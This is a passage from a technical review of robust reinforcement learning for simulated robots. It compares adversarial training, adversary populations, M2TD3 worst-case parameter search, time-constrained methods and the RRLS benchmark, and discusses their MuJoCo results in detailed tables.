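where Q(s, a) is the reward for carrying out a plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent can simply take the action with the highest Q, so it never needs to act at random. Tessler and colleagues also prove that a form of alternating training converges to the equilibrium here, if the number of states is finite and every calculation is exact. The agent finds its best response to the current adversary, and the adversary then takes the most harmful action according to the current values. The distance from the equilibrium value shrinks at least by the discount factor in every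 round.

The noisy version has no such guarantee, because the two actions combine and each player's best choice depends on the other's. Tessler and colleagues give a single-state example in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the action the robot carries out, so the extremes earn the most. With α = 0.1, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary does best by always playing −1. The robot then carries out an action of 0.8 and earns 0.64, and no other fixed action by the agent earns more.

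If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01·ā². The adversary's best choice is ā = 0, which leaves the agent with 0.81. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies (fixed actions), and the agent has to randomize to get the higher reward.

Tessler and colleagues ignored this complication in their experiments. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a network to output exactly one action for each state, and they acknowledge that searching only such policies is suboptimal for the noisy version. They tuned both versions on Hopper, testing five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates and three kinds of exploration noise. They ran each combination with five seeds and tested it on torso masses that did not occur in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between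 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive, but slight changes in the settings could change its performance radically.

Tessler and colleagues applied the settings they had tuned on Hopper to other simulated robots. Both versions did better than plain DDPG on most of them, even without any disturbance, but the probabilistic version did worse on the inverted pendulum. The researchers suggest that these settings may not suit every task, and that an adversary with this much control may make it impossible to balance a pole.

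Some of the improvement may come from better exploration. The probabilistic version beat the baseline even without exploration noise, because the adversary's interventions forced the agent into unfamiliar situations. In another test, the agent collected data without disturbances but updated its policy as if an adversary were present. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, while the probabilistic version needed the adversary's actual disturbances.

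### The robot in the wind

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) argues that a single adversary often fails to make a policy robust. Its example is a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. It still leans when the wind stops and may fall over, and a wind from the south would be even worse.

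Making the adversary random does not solve the problem if it uses a standard random policy, which adds fresh noise to its action at every step. If the noise is small, the robot can still lean against the average wind, and if it is large, the gusts mostly cancel. Over 100 steps, a wind of strength 1 that picks its direction at random at each step typically produces a net push of about 10, compared with 100 for a steady wind. The robot therefore never learns to handle a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

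To teach the agent this, the adversary would have to choose a side at the start of each episode and keep to it, which a group of networks can do but a single network that sees only the current state cannot.

### Drawing an adversary from a population

Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), the method of Vinitsky and colleagues, trains one agent against n adversaries. Each iteration has three steps:

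1. At the start of every episode, draw one of the n adversaries with equal probability. It disturbs the agent's actions until the episode ends.
2. Update the agent with PPO on all the episodes.
3. Update each adversary with PPO on only the episodes in which it took part, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own.

The adversaries start from different random weights, and nothing in their reward encourages them to differ. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on competition to make them diverse. If the robot learns to lean north against one adversary, another can do more damage by pushing from the south.

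RAP's objective is

max over θ, min over φ₁, …, φₙ, of (1/n)·Σ R(θ, φᵢ),

where θ stands for the agent's weights, φᵢ for the weights of adversary i, and R for the expected return when the two meet. If every adversary responded perfectly to the current policy, all n would be equally harmful, and the average would equal the return against one perfect adversary. The best policy would then be the same as with a single adversary. A population can therefore help only through the course of training, in which real adversaries learn slowly and settle on different attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues say that they have no compelling theoretical explanation for the benefit. The population might approximate a random strategy, or it might just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a random input, which would show whether it could then do as well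 as a population.

### The experiments and the swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on Hopper, the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant. They used a slightly different noisy version, which adds the adversary's action to the agent's without scaling the agent's down. The agent's actions range from −1 to 1 and the adversary's from −0.25 to 0.25. They limited each action separately because a limit on the sum would let the agent cancel some disturbances by always commanding full torque.

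Vinitsky and colleagues used validation environments that multiply the torso mass by one factor and all friction values by another. For Hopper, both factors range from 0.7 to 1.3. For the half-cheetah and the ant, the mass factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction factor from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose each method's hyperparameters by its mean return in these environments, then trained ten seeds with the chosen values. They also ran eight held-out tests per robot, which give some body parts or the floor the highest friction in the range and everything else the lowest.

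The baselines were plain PPO, PPO with a single adversary, and domain randomization. Domain randomization sampled masses and frictions from the validation range during training. This makes it a strong baseline, because the adversarial methods were trained without varying mass or friction.

To check whether agents overfit to their own adversaries, Vinitsky and colleagues tested them against adversaries from other seeds. Agents trained against one adversary earned a high return against it but did extremely poorly against the adversary from any other seed. Agents trained against three adversaries generally still performed well against those from other seeds. The high return at the end of single-adversary training is therefore misleading, because the agent has learned to handle only one kind of disturbance.

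Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the adversaries in a population might be weaker, which would also make them easier to withstand. The swap test is also milder than the standard for robustness in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021), which is a policy's return against the worst adversary for that policy. The adversaries in the swap test come from other seeds and have learned to exploit different agents.

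### Averages and minima on the held-out tests

The table gives each method's mean return over the eight held-out tests, the figure Vinitsky and colleagues emphasize, and its return on its worst test. Both are averages over seeds, so individual policies may have scored below even the worst-test figure.

| Robot and measure | Plain PPO | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
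|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mean | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Hopper, worst test | 410 | 1560 | 490 | 600 | 580 |
| Half-cheetah, mean | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Half-cheetah, worst test | 4400 | 2800 | 5110 | 4960 | 5560 |
| Ant, mean | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |
| Ant, worst test | 130 | 700 | 420 | 210 | 160 |

Three adversaries give a higher mean score than one on every robot, by 75% on Hopper, 7% on the half-cheetah and 2% on the ant. On the worst test, three adversaries are only 110 points ahead of one on Hopper and are behind on the other two robots. The half-cheetah is the only robot on which a population has the best worst-test score, and it takes five adversaries to get it.

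On Hopper, training with three adversaries and domain randomization gave nearly the same mean return, but the three-adversary policies' returns varied much more across tests. In five of the tests, these policies earned between 2,080 and 2,240, while domain randomization earned 1,560 to 1,650. In the other three, the three-adversary policies earned about 600, while domain randomization earned about 1,700. A return of 600 is less than Hopper earns by standing still, which suggests that the robot usually fell early. A designer who cares about the worst case would choose domain randomization here.

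The results also show that a single adversary can help, though not reliably. On Hopper, one adversary lowered the mean return in the validation environments by 7% compared with plain PPO but nearly doubled it on the held-out tests. On the other two robots, it changed the validation result by about 1% or less. The original RARL experiments showed more consistent gains, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this was because RARL's adversary pushed on hand-picked parts of the robot.

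On Hopper, held-out returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined as it increased to eleven. Training used 100,000 simulation steps per iteration regardless of population size, so each adversary learned from about 33,000 steps in a population of three and about 9,000 in a population of eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues expected the smaller batches to produce poorly trained adversaries that the agent could exploit, but they did not test this explanation separately.

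### Why domain randomization failed on the half-cheetah

On the half-cheetah, domain randomization did worse than plain PPO even in the validation environments, with a mean return of 3,864 against 5,659. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the domain-randomized policy did much better at low friction than elsewhere. They attribute this to the average objective, which lets a policy do worse in some environments in exchange for doing better in others.

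That can't be the whole explanation, because domain randomization was maximizing the average return over almost exactly these environments, and plain PPO's policies show that an average of at least 5,659 was possible. Domain randomization therefore failed at its own objective. Vinitsky and colleagues also conclude that optimization difficulties contributed.

They fixed the problem by changing the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, which made domain randomization the most robust method in the comparison. The new range leaves out the most slippery surfaces and is centred on the default friction of 1, which the old range did not include. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, domain randomization doubled PPO's score on the half-cheetah, so the robot itself is not the obstacle.

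Adversarial training avoids this problem because it needs no friction range. It still requires a limit on the adversary's strength, and these experiments used the validation environments to help choose hyperparameters for every method.

### Later work on populations

Two years later, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found a similar benefit in two simple competitive games. It measured how long a new opponent had to train before it could exploit the finished agent. Agents trained against a population took longer to exploit, and larger populations increased that time further. The opponents were other players, so the result supports the argument about overfitting but does not show that populations help when masses or friction change.

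Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that RAP gives too little weight to the worst adversary. Suppose an agent's return is 3,000 against each of four adversaries and 500 against the fifth. Its average return is 2,500, and only a fifth of its training episodes involve the fifth adversary. Their method, ROLAH, estimates the agent's return against every adversary, then trains the agent against only the k most harmful ones and updates only those k. This applies EPOpt's idea to adversaries instead of episodes, and Vinitsky and colleagues had already suggested something similar.

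Dong and colleagues compared the methods on three robots, using TRPO and adversaries that apply external forces to the body, as in RARL. They tested each policy without an adversary, then against new adversaries trained to defeat it. The table shows normalized returns.

| Robot and test | Plain TRPO | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
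| Half-cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

RAP clearly outperforms training against a single adversary on the hopper, but only slightly on the half-cheetah. On the walker, RAP does no better than RARL against a new adversary and loses about half of its undisturbed return. ROLAH has the highest return against new adversaries on all three robots, although the results vary widely. On the half-cheetah, for example, the standard deviation is 0.21 for ROLAH and 0.36 for RAP.

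The theory behind ROLAH is less convincing than these results. Dong and colleagues prove that a random sample of adversaries probably includes one that is nearly as harmful as the worst. If 5% of all possible adversaries are nearly that harmful, a sample of 59 includes at least one with 95% probability. But the proof assumes that halving the allowed gap from the worst adversary only halves this share. For a neural network with thousands of weights, the share would normally shrink far faster, so a small random sample gives no such assurance. The proof also covers fixed random adversaries, while ROLAH's adversaries learn.

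Other methods build up the population over time. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes two, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) and the double-oracle method, which repeatedly add a new best response to the population and calculate how often to use each member. According to *DiffFP* (2025), a limited computing budget forces such methods to stop training each new member early, which fills the population with weak policies. The paper also describes population methods as sensitive to how the experimenter tunes the adversaries, with diminishing returns as the population grows.

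Several recent methods keep a single adversary but change its reward, the way they look for an equilibrium, or the critic. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, attributes overfitting to adversaries that stop improving in a zero-sum game. It therefore gives the adversary a separate reward for causing unsafe failures, in addition to rewarding it for lowering the robot's return. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones against an adversary that disturbs their actions, and looks for a mixed-strategy equilibrium by sampling network weights, as MixedNE-LD does. *UACER* (2025) combines an adversary that applies outside forces with an ensemble of critics.

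Tests against adversaries have also become much larger. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that adversary settings which defeat one robust agent often fail against another, so a small set of adversaries can make an agent look safer than it is. The paper tests each agent against 1,296 adversaries of one type, 600 of a second and 432 of a third, whereas earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. It also recommends reporting the minimum return and the CVaR over all adversaries.

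## M2TD3: searching for the worst simulator parameters

RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot, and an action adversary acts through the robot's motors. M2TD3 (max-min twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) instead lets the adversary set the masses and friction. Tanabe and colleagues designed it for the max-min objective, so training searches for the simulator parameters at which the current policy earns the least and improves the policy there. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization (DR) on most of their tasks. DR had the higher average return on most tasks, but often not on the same ones where M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return.

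The method requires a simulator that the experimenter can set to any parameter combination ξ in the uncertainty set at the start of an episode. It also assumes that the real environment matches a single one of these combinations throughout an episode. Tanabe and colleagues give the examples of factory robot arms that differ slightly from one unit to the next and an arm that wears out so slowly that its dynamics barely change during an episode. The trained policy takes only the state as input, so nobody has to measure the real robot's parameters.

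### A critic that takes the parameters as input

M2TD3 builds on TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Both TD3 and DDPG train a critic alongside the policy, using random samples from a replay buffer of past steps, so each simulated step can be used in many updates. TD3 uses the lower estimate of two critics, as SAC does, and updates the policy less often than the critics.

An ordinary critic estimates Q(s, a) from the state and action. In M2TD3 the dynamics parameters are a third input, and training pushes the critic towards

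Q(s, a, ξ) = r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′), ξ).

The same ξ appears on both sides because the parameters stay fixed within an episode. Without running the simulator, a well-trained critic can estimate how the current policy would do with a heavier torso. Its gradient also gives the direction in which a small change in mass or friction would lower the return fastest.

Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each episode, choose ξ. For the first 100,000 steps of training, draw it uniformly from the whole uncertainty set. After that, draw it from around the current candidates for the worst parameters.
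2. Run the policy with added noise, and store every step together with ξ.
3. After each step, update the critics on 100 stored steps.
4. After every second step, estimate the policy's return under each of five candidates, averaged over 100 stored states, and select the candidate with the lowest estimate.
5. Adjust the policy slightly to raise that estimate, and adjust the selected candidate slightly to lower it.
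6. Replace a candidate with a random draw if it lies too close to another one, or if it accounts for no more than 5% of recent selections.

Step 5 replaces RARL's alternating phases with small simultaneous steps, which avoid the divergence in the two-number game described earlier. The critic also stays valid when the adversary changes, because it takes the simulator parameters as an input.

### Why there are several candidates

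Suppose a policy does badly with very light and very heavy torsos but well in between. If the only candidate is at the light end, training improves the policy there, perhaps at the expense of heavy torsos. The candidate will not reach the heavy end, because it always moves towards lower returns and would have to pass through the middle, where returns are higher. With five candidates, one may already be at the heavy end, and training switches to it as soon as its estimated return is the lowest.

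Step 6 keeps the candidates useful. The algorithm updates its record of selections faster after short episodes, which often mean that the robot fell because the parameters were bad. A candidate that is never the worst drops from a 20% share to 5% in about 70 updates if episodes last 50 steps, and in about 1,400 updates if they last 1,000 steps.

Step 1 has to draw training environments from the whole set so that the critic can be used to locate the worst parameters. But step 4 averages over stored states, many of which then come from robots with other parameters. A heavy robot may spend much of its time in a crouch that a light one rarely enters, so the average can be a poor estimate of how the heavy robot would do. M2TD3 therefore starts with a wide spread around the candidates and narrows it to a tenth of its initial size by the middle of training.

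### Results on 19 tasks

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task has one to three uncertain parameters, and its name includes that number. They trained ten policies per method on each task, for 2 million steps with one uncertain parameter, 4 million with two and 5 million with three. They then tested each policy on a grid with ten values per parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, and ran 30 episodes in each. The worst-case return is the lowest mean return on the grid, and the average return is the mean over the grid.

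The parameter ranges are wide. The ant's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, with a default of 0.33, and its front left leg can have up to 75 times its default mass. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, the torso is always lighter than the default.

| Task | Uncertain parameters | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: DR | Average: M2TD3 | Average: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | Torso mass | 3840 | 3510 | 4510 | 5250 |
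| Ant 2 | + front left leg mass | 4130 | 1640 | 5440 | 6320 |
| Ant 3 | + front right leg mass | 100 | −320 | 2660 | 3620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 3140 | 3190 | 3890 | 5930 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | + torso mass | 2610 | 2120 | 4350 | 5790 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | + back thigh mass | 930 | 1090 | 3790 | 5540 |
| Hopper 1 | Friction | 621 | 528 | 2680 | 2570 |
| Hopper 2 | + torso mass | 533 | 468 | 2510 | 1890 |
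| Hopper 3 | + thigh mass | 284 | 210 | 850 | 1500 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | Torso mass | 93300 | 96800 | 108000 | 112000 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | + right foot mass | 65000 | 73100 | 97000 | 106000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | + left thigh mass | 62000 | 54100 | 109000 | 104000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | Pole mass | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | + cart mass | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |
| Walker 1 | Friction | 2830 | 2190 | 3700 | 3590 |
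| Walker 2 | + torso mass | 3140 | 2310 | 4720 | 4540 |
| Walker 3 | + thigh mass | 1940 | 1320 | 4270 | 4480 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Friction, smaller range | 5270 | 6760 | 6000 | 8110 |
| Small Hopper 1 | Friction, smaller range | 2880 | 3420 | 2960 | 3440 |

M2TD3 has the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, and DR has the higher average return in 13. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Counting only differences of at least two standard errors, M2TD3 leads on worst-case return in seven tasks and DR in one, while DR leads on average return in nine and M2TD3 in one.

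M2TD3 shows the expected tradeoff against DR, a better worst case but a lower average, in only seven tasks. It beats DR on both measures in six others, and DR beats it on both in the remaining six. A designer therefore can't assume that DR will give the better average or that M2TD3 will give the better worst case.

### A pendulum, an ant and a half-cheetah

In InvertedPendulum 1, the pole mass varies from 1 to 31 and the highest possible return is 1,000. DR's average return is 932, but its return in the worst environment is only 318. Nine perfect scores and one score of 318 would average 932, so the DR policies must fail at essentially one of the ten test masses. That mass is at the light end of the range, where Tanabe and colleagues found that DR performs poorly. Poles lighter than the second test mass make up only 11% of DR's training draws. M2TD3 raises the worst-case return to 822 and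 has a slightly higher average than DR.

The tradeoff is clearest on Ant 2. M2TD3's average return was 880 points (14%) lower than domain randomization's, but its worst-case return was 2,490 points higher. Plain TD3, trained only on the default ant, had an average return of 2,280 and a worst-case return of 1,590. Domain randomization almost tripled that average but raised the worst-case return by only 50 points.

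M2TD3's worst-case return is higher on Ant 2 than on Ant 1, which should be impossible for optimal policies because Ant 2's uncertainty set includes Ant 1's. The likely reason is that training lasted twice as long on Ant 2, so the Ant 1 policies probably had room to improve.

On HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3's average return is about a third lower than DR's (3,890 against 5,930), and its worst-case return is no better. Its returns vary less across friction values, but only because they are lower at the easy ones. During training, the worst friction value kept switching between 0.1, about 0.5 and 4.0. The candidates followed these changes, so M2TD3 did not simply fail to find the hard environments. The repeated switching may still have slowed learning, since each switch changes what the policy has to learn.

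### Why a smaller uncertainty set favours domain randomization

The two "small" tasks lower the maximum friction from 4.0 to 3.0 for the half-cheetah and from 3.0 to 2.0 for Hopper. Worst-case returns rise sharply for both methods, but more for DR, which overtakes M2TD3 on Hopper and pulls well ahead on the half-cheetah.

On Small HalfCheetah 1, DR's worst-case return of 6,760 is higher than M2TD3's average of 6,000. The same is true on Small Hopper 1, where DR's worst-case return is 3,420 and M2TD3's average is 2,960. M2TD3 therefore failed at its own objective of maximizing worst-case return on these tasks, since DR produced policies with a much higher minimum.

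Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of max-min optimization. An average is easier to improve because every training environment contributes to it, whereas M2TD3 relies on its critic to identify the worst environment correctly. If a policy's return varies little across the set, its minimum is close to its average, so raising the average a lot also raises the minimum. On Small HalfCheetah 1, DR's average is 2,110 points above M2TD3's, and DR's worst case is only 1,350 points below its own average.

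Robust training is hardly needed on Small Hopper 1, where plain TD3, trained at the default friction, has a worst-case return of 2,840, about the same as M2TD3. On the full range of Hopper 1, plain TD3's worst-case return is 400, so nearly all of the difficulty comes from friction above 2.0. Whether M2TD3 looks useful on Hopper therefore depends on the upper limit the experimenter sets for friction.

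### Testing the parts of the method

Tanabe and colleagues changed the number of candidates and the redrawing rules on InvertedPendulum 1. The table gives means and standard errors over ten runs.

| Version | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates (standard) | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
| One candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
| Ten candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
| Five, without redrawing duplicates | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |
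| Five, without redrawing idle candidates | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |

More candidates give better results. Redrawing idle candidates seems important, but redrawing duplicates does not seem to help on this task. These results are suggestive at best, because the standard version leads the one-candidate version by only about 1.4 standard errors.

A worst-case return of 907 can also come from different kinds of failure. Without the redrawing of duplicates, the worst-case and average returns are almost equal, as they would be if nine runs were perfect and one failed at every pole mass. With ten candidates, the average is much higher than the worst case, so the failures must be limited to a few masses.

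### How much of the gain comes from TD3

Tanabe and colleagues also compared M2TD3 with RARL, but they changed RARL's adversary to set the dynamics parameters instead of applying forces, and its base learner to DDPG. Since M2TD3 uses TD3, a direct comparison mixes the effect of the method with that of the base learner.

M2-DDPG, a version of M2TD3 built on DDPG, helps separate the two. The table shows worst-case returns on five of the tasks with one uncertain parameter, including those for RARL with its original base learner, TRPO.

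| Task | RARL on TRPO | RARL on DDPG | M2-DDPG | M2TD3 | DR on TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | −49 | −1240 | 1280 | 3840 | 3510 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | −306 | −550 | 2240 | 3140 | 3190 |
| Hopper 1 | 289 | 332 | 538 | 621 | 528 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 44 | 153 | 649 | 822 | 318 |
| Walker 1 | 296 | 90 | 1190 | 2830 | 2190 |

M2-DDPG has higher worst-case and average returns than RARL with DDPG in all 19 tasks, so the method makes a difference. The base learner also matters a great deal. On Walker 1, M2TD3 scores 2,740 points more than RARL with DDPG, of which 1,100 come from changing the method and 1,640 from replacing DDPG with TD3.

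Domain randomization (DR) on TD3 has a higher worst-case return than M2-DDPG in 12 of the 19 tasks. If Tanabe and colleagues had built their method only on DDPG and compared it with DR on TD3, DR would have looked like the better way to improve the worst case.

RARL also scores poorly when trained with TRPO, but these results are weak evidence about its robustness because the policies had barely learned to move, whatever the friction. RARL on TRPO averages only 379 over the whole grid on Walker 1 and 349 on Hopper 1, while the best RARL policies in the original force experiments earned 5,854 and 3,590 on these robots. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the low scores to the alternating updates and to TRPO's need for more data, as it can't reuse old steps from a replay buffer.

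A smaller experiment compares M2TD3 and RARL more fairly, because it builds both on TD3 and uses the kind of force adversaries that Pinto and colleagues designed RARL for. M2TD3 has only one adversary here, so the experiment doesn't test its use of multiple candidates. Tanabe and colleagues trained five policies per method, then trained three new adversaries against each policy. They recorded the lowest return that any of these adversaries caused at any checkpoint.

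| Robot | Plain TD3 | DR | RARL on TD3 | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10200 | 11200 | 10000 | 10700 |
| Hopper | 500 | 1790 | 820 | 2640 |
| Inverted pendulum | 30 | 230 | 40 | 830 |
| Swimmer | 96 | 60 | 80 | 114 |
| Walker | 3740 | 3610 | 3110 | 4260 |

M2TD3 has a higher worst-case return than RARL on all five robots, although with five runs each the lead is clear only on the pendulum and the swimmer. Its return is also higher than RARL's on all five when nothing disturbs the robot. RARL on TD3 does worse than plain TD3 on three of the five. These results support using simultaneous updates and a critic that takes the adversary's action as input, but we cannot tell from them which of the two matters more.

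### An adversary that is too strong

M3DDPG, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019 for tasks with several agents, also has a critic that takes the adversary's choice as an input. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it to uncertain dynamics parameters. Its critic learns from

Q(s, a, ξ) = r + γ·min Q(s′, π(s′), ξ′), over all ξ′ in U.

The minimum lets the adversary choose new parameters at every later step. M3DDPG therefore trains for time-varying uncertainty, while the parameters stay fixed in the test environments.

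M2-DDPG has a higher worst-case return than M3DDPG in 17 of the 19 tasks and a higher average return in 18. On HalfCheetah 1, the worst-case return is 2,240 for M2-DDPG and −130 for M3DDPG. In the force experiment, where the adversary actually can change its push at every step, the two methods' worst-case returns are within about 15% of each other on four of the five robots. This supports the explanation that M3DDPG did poorly because it was trained for the wrong kind of uncertainty.

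### Parameters that can change only slowly

Many real parameters neither stay fixed nor jump at every step. A rod wears down and traffic builds up over an hour. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, model such cases by limiting how far the parameters can move in one step:

‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖ ≤ L.

The parameters are static at L = 0, and with a large enough L the adversary can choose any values in their ranges at every step. In training, Zouitine and colleagues scaled every parameter to between 0 and 1 and set L to 0.001, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps, a full episode, to cross its range.

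The adversary's action is now a small change b, and the current parameters become part of the state. The optimal value satisfies

v(s, ξ) = max over a, min over b, of E[r + γ·v(s′, ξ + b)], with ‖b‖ ≤ L.

Applying this equation repeatedly converges if the policy can observe ξ. Zouitine and colleagues call this version Oracle-TC. They also train two versions that don't observe ξ, because real robots rarely have access to it. Stacked-TC uses the previous state and action as clues to ξ, and plain TC uses only the current state.

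The guarantee for these two versions is much weaker, because it only limits how fast the worst-case return can change. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a return can't exceed 100. If the transition probabilities shift by 0.001 per step, the bound grows by 9.9 per step and exceeds 100 after 11 steps, so it has little practical value.

Zouitine and colleagues combined the time constraint with both RARL and M2TD3, using TD3 for every method. They trained ten policies each on five of the robots, with the same three-parameter sets as Tanabe and colleagues. Besides adding the time constraint, TC-M2TD3 replaces M2TD3's multiple candidates and redrawing with an adversary network that responds to the current state, action and parameters.

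The table shows returns on a static grid of 1,000 environments, for policies that see only the current state.

| Robot | Worst case: M2TD3 | DR | TC-M2TD3 | Average: M2TD3 | DR | TC-M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2323 | 20 | −271 | 5577 | 7501 | 7367 |
| Half-cheetah | 2032 | 2211 | 3287 | 4001 | 6170 | 8468 |
| Hopper | 274 | 245 | 333 | 1193 | 1688 | 2757 |
| Humanoid | 71901 | 64887 | 73428 | 109598 | 110940 | 130305 |
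| Walker | 2214 | 1318 | 2604 | 4311 | 4611 | 5071 |

The M2TD3 and DR columns also repeat the earlier experiment on the three-parameter tasks. M2TD3 again has the better worst case on every robot except the half-cheetah, and DR has the better average on all five. The size of the returns is less reproducible. For example, M2TD3's worst-case return on the ant is 2,323 here, compared with 100 in the original experiment.

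TC-M2TD3 has the highest average return on four robots. It also has the highest worst-case return on every robot except the ant, where it loses all of M2TD3's advantage. Zouitine and colleagues scale the results so that plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. TC-M2TD3's overall worst-case score of 1.02 does not reflect its failure on the ant. The worst-case returns also vary widely between runs.

The researchers also trained a new, slow-moving adversary against each finished policy. On the same scale, TC-M2TD3 scored 2.9, DR 1.47 and M2TD3 1.0. This test favours methods that trained against the same kind of adversary, so the results from the static grid are stronger evidence.

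Zouitine and colleagues explain the gains by arguing that existing robust methods let the parameters change freely at every step and so produce overly cautious policies. That description fits M3DDPG, but M2TD3 already keeps the parameters fixed within an episode, so overly fast changes cannot explain why its average is lower than TC-M2TD3's.

A more likely explanation is that the time-constrained adversary is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps ahead hardly count, and in 100 steps the adversary can move the parameters by only 0.1. If episodes start from random parameters, training is close to domain randomization with a slow drift. TC-RARL's results fit this explanation, because its average return is close to DR's on all five robots.

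TC-M2TD3 does much better than TC-RARL on average. One important difference is that TC-M2TD3's critic receives the simulator parameters as input, so it can learn that a low return came from a heavy torso and not from a bad action. Testing domain randomization with the same kind of critic would help show whether this difference explains the gap, but the experiments did not include it.

These methods add a modest amount of training time. On one desktop computer, plain TD3 took 14 hours, M2TD3 and each of the time-constrained versions took 16, and RARL took 18. The robust methods all still depend on the experimenter's choice of parameters, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that robustness may decline under disturbances outside the chosen set.

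*TCRL* (2026) limits how fast the disturbance can change in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy must maximize reward while keeping costs within limits. The limit on change grows at each step by a fraction α of the size of the previous disturbance, so the adversary starts out slow but can later make abrupt changes. For example, if α is 0.1, the limit starts at 0.01, and every disturbance has size 0.1, the limit reaches 0.2 after 19 steps, which is enough for the disturbance to reverse direction completely in one step.

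*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) trains a policy and the parameters of the dynamics with a double-loop gradient method. Its convergence analysis assumes a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which in its standard form means that the gradient can be zero only at a global optimum. M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst parameters because neural-network critics can violate this condition, and a single candidate can then get stuck at parameters that are only locally the worst.

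## RRLS: robust methods compared on one learner and one test grid

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on tasks they had designed themselves, and in most of their experiments RARL ran on a weaker base learner. In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), which turns those tasks into a public benchmark with fixed parameter ranges and test environments. They used it to compare M2TD3, domain randomization (DR), RARL and an action adversary, all with TD3 as the base learner. M2TD3 had the best worst-case score, and DR had the best average score. RARL and the action adversary did much worse, but they had trained against disturbances that differ from those in the test.

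### Six robots and up to 1,000 test environments

RRLS has six simulated robots: the ant, half-cheetah, hopper, walker, inverted pendulum and a humanoid that starts on the ground and has to stand up. Each robot has uncertainty sets with one, two or three dynamics parameters, except the pendulum, which has at most two. The table shows the three-parameter sets, with default values in brackets.

| Robot | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
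|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1 to 3 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01 to 3 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01 to 3 (0.06) |
| Half-cheetah | Friction 0.1 to 4 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1 to 7 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1 to 3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1 to 3 (1.0) | Torso mass 0.1 to 3 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1 to 4 (3.93) |
| Humanoid | Torso mass 0.1 to 16 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1 to 5 (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1 to 8 (4.53) |
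| Walker | Friction 0.1 to 4 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1 to 5 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1 to 6 (3.93) |

Many defaults lie near one end of the range, and the hopper's default torso mass is outside it altogether.

These ranges come from Tanabe and colleagues, with one important difference. When friction is the half-cheetah's only uncertain parameter, its upper limit is 3.0 in RRLS and 4.0 in the original HalfCheetah 1 task. The RRLS version of that task therefore uses the narrower range, on which DR did better than M2TD3 in the original experiments.

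RRLS also includes force-based sets modelled on the original RARL experiments. In these, an adversary can push on chosen parts of the robot with a force between −3 and 3 in each direction. The hopper's set has two forces on the foot, and the half-cheetah's has six across the torso and both feet.

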